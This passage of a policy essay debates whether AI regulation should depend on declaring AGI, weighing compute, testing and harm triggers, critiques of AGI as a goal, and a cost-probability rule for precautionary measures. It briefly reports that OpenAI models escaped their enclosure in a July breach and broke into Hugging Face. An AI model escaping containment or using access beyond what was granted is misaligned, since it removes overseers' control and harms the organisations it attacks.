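|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | Whoever picks the definition | Disputed | Argue about the definition | Badly, because the meaning keeps changing |
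| Training compute | The developer, from records an inspector can check | Almost certainly | Train a small model to imitate a large one | Badly, unless officials update the number |
| Dangerous ability | Whoever runs the tests | Yes, for hacking, by OpenAI's own rating | Test gently | Fairly well, if testers keep replacing old tests |
| Harm done | Investigators and courts | Apparently not on SB 53's scale | Hide it or blame the user | Well, but it comes too late for the first victims |

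The best law would probably combine compute, test results and harm. Regulators can easily check how much compute a developer uses, so the law can use that to determine which developers must submit to testing. The test results can then determine what safeguards they need, and if those safeguards fail, liability can be based on the harm caused. Making such a law also depend on AGI would only add a dispute about whether AGI has been reached.

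### Is AGI a milestone at all?

In May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event". OpenAI had just released o3, and the economist Tyler Cowen had called it AGI, saying he knew AGI when he saw it.

They compare AGI to the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed the world at once. They say the arrival of AGI would be neither impossible to miss nor immediate in its effects.

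Nobody can observe whether AGI has been reached, because every kind of definition fails. Some definitions depend on AI's impact, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, but impact depends on the world as well as the machine. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on patients, which we shouldn't. Other definitions depend on whether a machine understands and reasons as people do, which is hard to see from outside. The rest depend on test scores, and companies can train AI to score well without making anything useful.

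This part has aged very well, as the dispute over Astra showed sixteen months later.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a system everyone accepted as AGI would not change the economy quickly. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because firms had to redesign products, retrain staff and reorganise. People would also move to work that machines hadn't yet taken over. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. Ajeya Cotra, debating him, asks what happens if models get better at applying what they learn where data is easy to collect to other settings.

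Astra's skill at games it had never seen is some evidence for Cotra's view, while the San Francisco shop that fell behind with its rent under an AI manager is evidence for Narayanan's. AI's trouble with booking travel also gives Narayanan's view a little support. He and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that nobody had released a useful AI agent for it, and on the day OpenAI launched Astra, Siegler was still complaining that his computer couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

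But slow adoption is mostly a reason to expect slow benefits. Harms can come sooner, because a hacker can use AI without retraining a workforce. The victim doesn't have to adopt it either, as when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They say we can choose to keep that power low, and they expect companies to have good business reasons for supervising AI, with regulation to back them up. They are right up to a point, but the models that escaped in the July breach had more power than anyone had meant to give them. Although one could blame the breach on a bad enclosure built by OpenAI, a sufficiently capable system makes bad enclosures more dangerous, so capability and power are harder to separate than their argument requires.

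Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no country can keep a lead in AI because knowledge of how to build models spreads too fast. They estimate that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind, and think this matters little if the economic effects take decades. They therefore conclude that export controls achieve little, and that a Manhattan Project for AGI is misguided because there would be no way to know when it was finished. The objection to a Manhattan Project is strong, and the US-China Commission's contradictory definition of AGI illustrates it. The objection to export controls depends on AI's effects being slow, so it fails for any danger that arrives quickly. The essay explicitly excludes military AI.

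Their least certain claim is that AGI won't soon lead to superintelligence. They expect bottlenecks such as the cost of computing to limit how fast AI can improve AI, but they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems in case they are. OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that Astra was the company's first release in which earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training. A government that wanted early warning would want to know how large that part was and whether it grows, but it wouldn't need to know whether Astra is AGI.

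A legislator can accept the essay's conclusion that governments shouldn't act on the announcement of AGI and still reject its conclusion that advanced AI won't bring sudden trouble. The first is easier to support because it requires only that the word "AGI" adds nothing to the test results. The second also requires slow adoption and reliable human control, and the events of 2026 have made both harder to rely on.

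The first argument also has a gap. If China believed Brockman and sped up its own AI programme, the US would have to respond to that, whether or not it believed him.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the term at an earlier stage, when researchers decide what to build. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

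- People use the same word and wrongly assume they have the same goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't prove anyone wrong.
- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money, luck or fashion picks the goal instead of its merits.
- Calling a tool "general" lets its builders put off deciding what it is for.
- Communities and disciplines outside AI have no say.

The $100 billion definition is one of their examples. They call it "a stark departure" from the definition in OpenAI's charter and doubt that focusing on profit will produce the most useful products. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of a single grand goal, and to let more people help choose them.

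They also consider the opposing view, that better definitions would solve the problem. They grant that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps and that they can't rule out a better attempt. But they reply that people want the term because it unifies the field, which works against having many goals. They also argue that the word carries so much cultural weight that it will keep feeding hype however carefully researchers define it.

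This argument against the research programme looks weaker than it did in 2025. Companies that set out to build general systems have since produced proofs that specialists had failed to find, so it is hard to maintain that the goal lacked scientific merit. The complaint about putting off decisions still holds, and it applies to law too. If a bill regulates "general" AI without saying which abilities matter, a court will have to decide later, with less expertise and during expensive litigation.

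### What a vague word is good for

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks AGI used to be a useful term. In 2026 she compared it to a fuzzy cloud. When the cloud was far away, people could point toward it even though its edges were unclear. Today's systems are inside it, meeting some definitions of AGI and falling well short of others, so the term no longer gives a clear direction. She suggests naming a specific development instead, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, or AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories and no longer needs people.

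One item on her list is AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause huge and permanent job losses. It shows why governments may still need a broad concept. If a machine can do a tenth of the work in one trade, the people it displaces can move to another. But if it does a tenth of the work in every trade this year and another tenth next year, they would have nowhere to go, even though results on any single test of legal, medical or programming skill wouldn't look very different. A ministry that tracked one occupation at a time could miss this harm because it comes from the breadth of the change. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that people will shift to tasks machines can't do assumes that machines won't learn those tasks too.

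Officials can plan for AGI, under that name or another, as long as no law takes effect automatically when someone declares that AGI has been reached. Governments already prepare for recessions this way, even though economists argue over when one has begun. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefits start when a state's unemployment figures pass set levels, whether or not anyone has declared a recession.

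In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) judged Astra to be only "proto-AGI", but he thinks a system could undermine the assumptions behind schooling long before every philosopher accepted it as AGI. A school deciding whether to set essays as homework can test how well the model answers essay questions, whether or not it counts as AGI.

### Is it wrong to legislate on a belief?

People who live under a law, and who bear the risks if there isn't one, have a claim to shape it. When most Americans think AI is developing too fast, a legislature that ignores them because some experts disagree replaces the public's judgement with that of unelected experts. It would also have to choose which experts to follow, and OpenAI's president and Gary Marcus would give it opposite advice.

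One objection is that consent doesn't count for much when it rests on a mistake. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing the wrong diagnosis hasn't meaningfully consented. It is worse if the surgeon profits from the error, and companies that sell chips or models help shape beliefs about AGI.

The objection applies to beliefs about facts, such as whether Astra can break into a network, on which voters have no special authority. But voters do have authority on how much danger to accept, who should gain, and which decisions a person should make. Most Americans in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge. They could be wrong about what applying a sentencing rule requires and still be entitled to a human judge because they want one.

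Lawmakers can also limit the damage from beliefs that turn out to be false by setting laws to expire. The American missile build-up outlasted belief in the missile gap partly because nothing forced anyone to review it. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so its supporters would have to make their case again with better evidence.

Precaution is another reason to act on a belief that may be false, because some harms are too grave or permanent to wait for proof. In March 2025, Salvaggio asked in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* why policymakers were acting as though they disagreed with most researchers. That is a fair question about a crash programme, but what most researchers expect isn't decisive for many other measures, just as someone who thinks a fire unlikely may still buy insurance.

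The usual objection, which Cass Sunstein has made for years, is that precaution can justify both acting and not acting. Slowing AI might delay a medicine, and that is a grave and permanent harm to anyone who dies waiting. One can't tell which choice is safer from the phrase "better safe than sorry" without comparing the harms of each.

### When people who disagree can agree

The rule that justified the Pentagon's steering committee at very low odds of AGI also shows when disagreement about the odds matters. A measure that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when p, the probability that the loss would otherwise happen, is above a threshold of C ÷ L. Suppose a compulsory testing programme would cost $5 billion and prevent a $100 billion disaster, which gives a threshold of 5%. A pause in development that cost $30 billion and prevented the same disaster would have a threshold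 of 30%. The table gives the expected gain or loss for people with different estimates of p.

| Estimate of p | Testing | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$2 billion | −$27 billion |
| 10% | +$5 billion | −$20 billion |
| 60% | +$55 billion | +$30 billion |

Someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% have very different expectations of the future, but both should vote for testing, so arguing about p wouldn't change either vote. The argument could change their votes on the pause, because the threshold for supporting it lies between their estimates.

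The probability that matters in this rule is the chance of the loss, not the chance of AGI. Suppose one senator thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI soon, but only a 5% chance that it would then cause the disaster. The chance of disaster is 3%, and the senator should oppose testing. A colleague who sees only a 10% chance of AGI, but an 80% chance that it would then cause the disaster, gets 8% and should support testing, despite being more sceptical about AGI. This may partly explain why surveys find that support for regulation is more closely associated with worry about AI than with belief in its abilities.

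The rule also assumes that the measure prevents every such disaster. If testing would prevent only 40% of them, the threshold rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the person who puts the probability at 10% should no longer support testing. Someone who takes L to be human extinction can set it so high that almost any measure passes at almost any probability, and the rule then can't help them choose between a committee and a worldwide ban.

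Most seriously, acting can add a danger of its own. Strict American rules might push the work to a less careful developer elsewhere. If acting creates a new chance q of the same disaster, it pays only when

p > C ÷ L + q

A q of 8% raises the threshold for testing from 5% to 13%. People who put p at 10% and people who put it at 60% no longer agree about testing, because only the second group is above the threshold, so they have to argue about both p and q.

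A crash programme to build AGI first may become more dangerous as officials grow surer that AGI is close, because they will race harder and rivals who see them racing will do the same. Greater confidence that AGI is near therefore need not make the programme a better idea.
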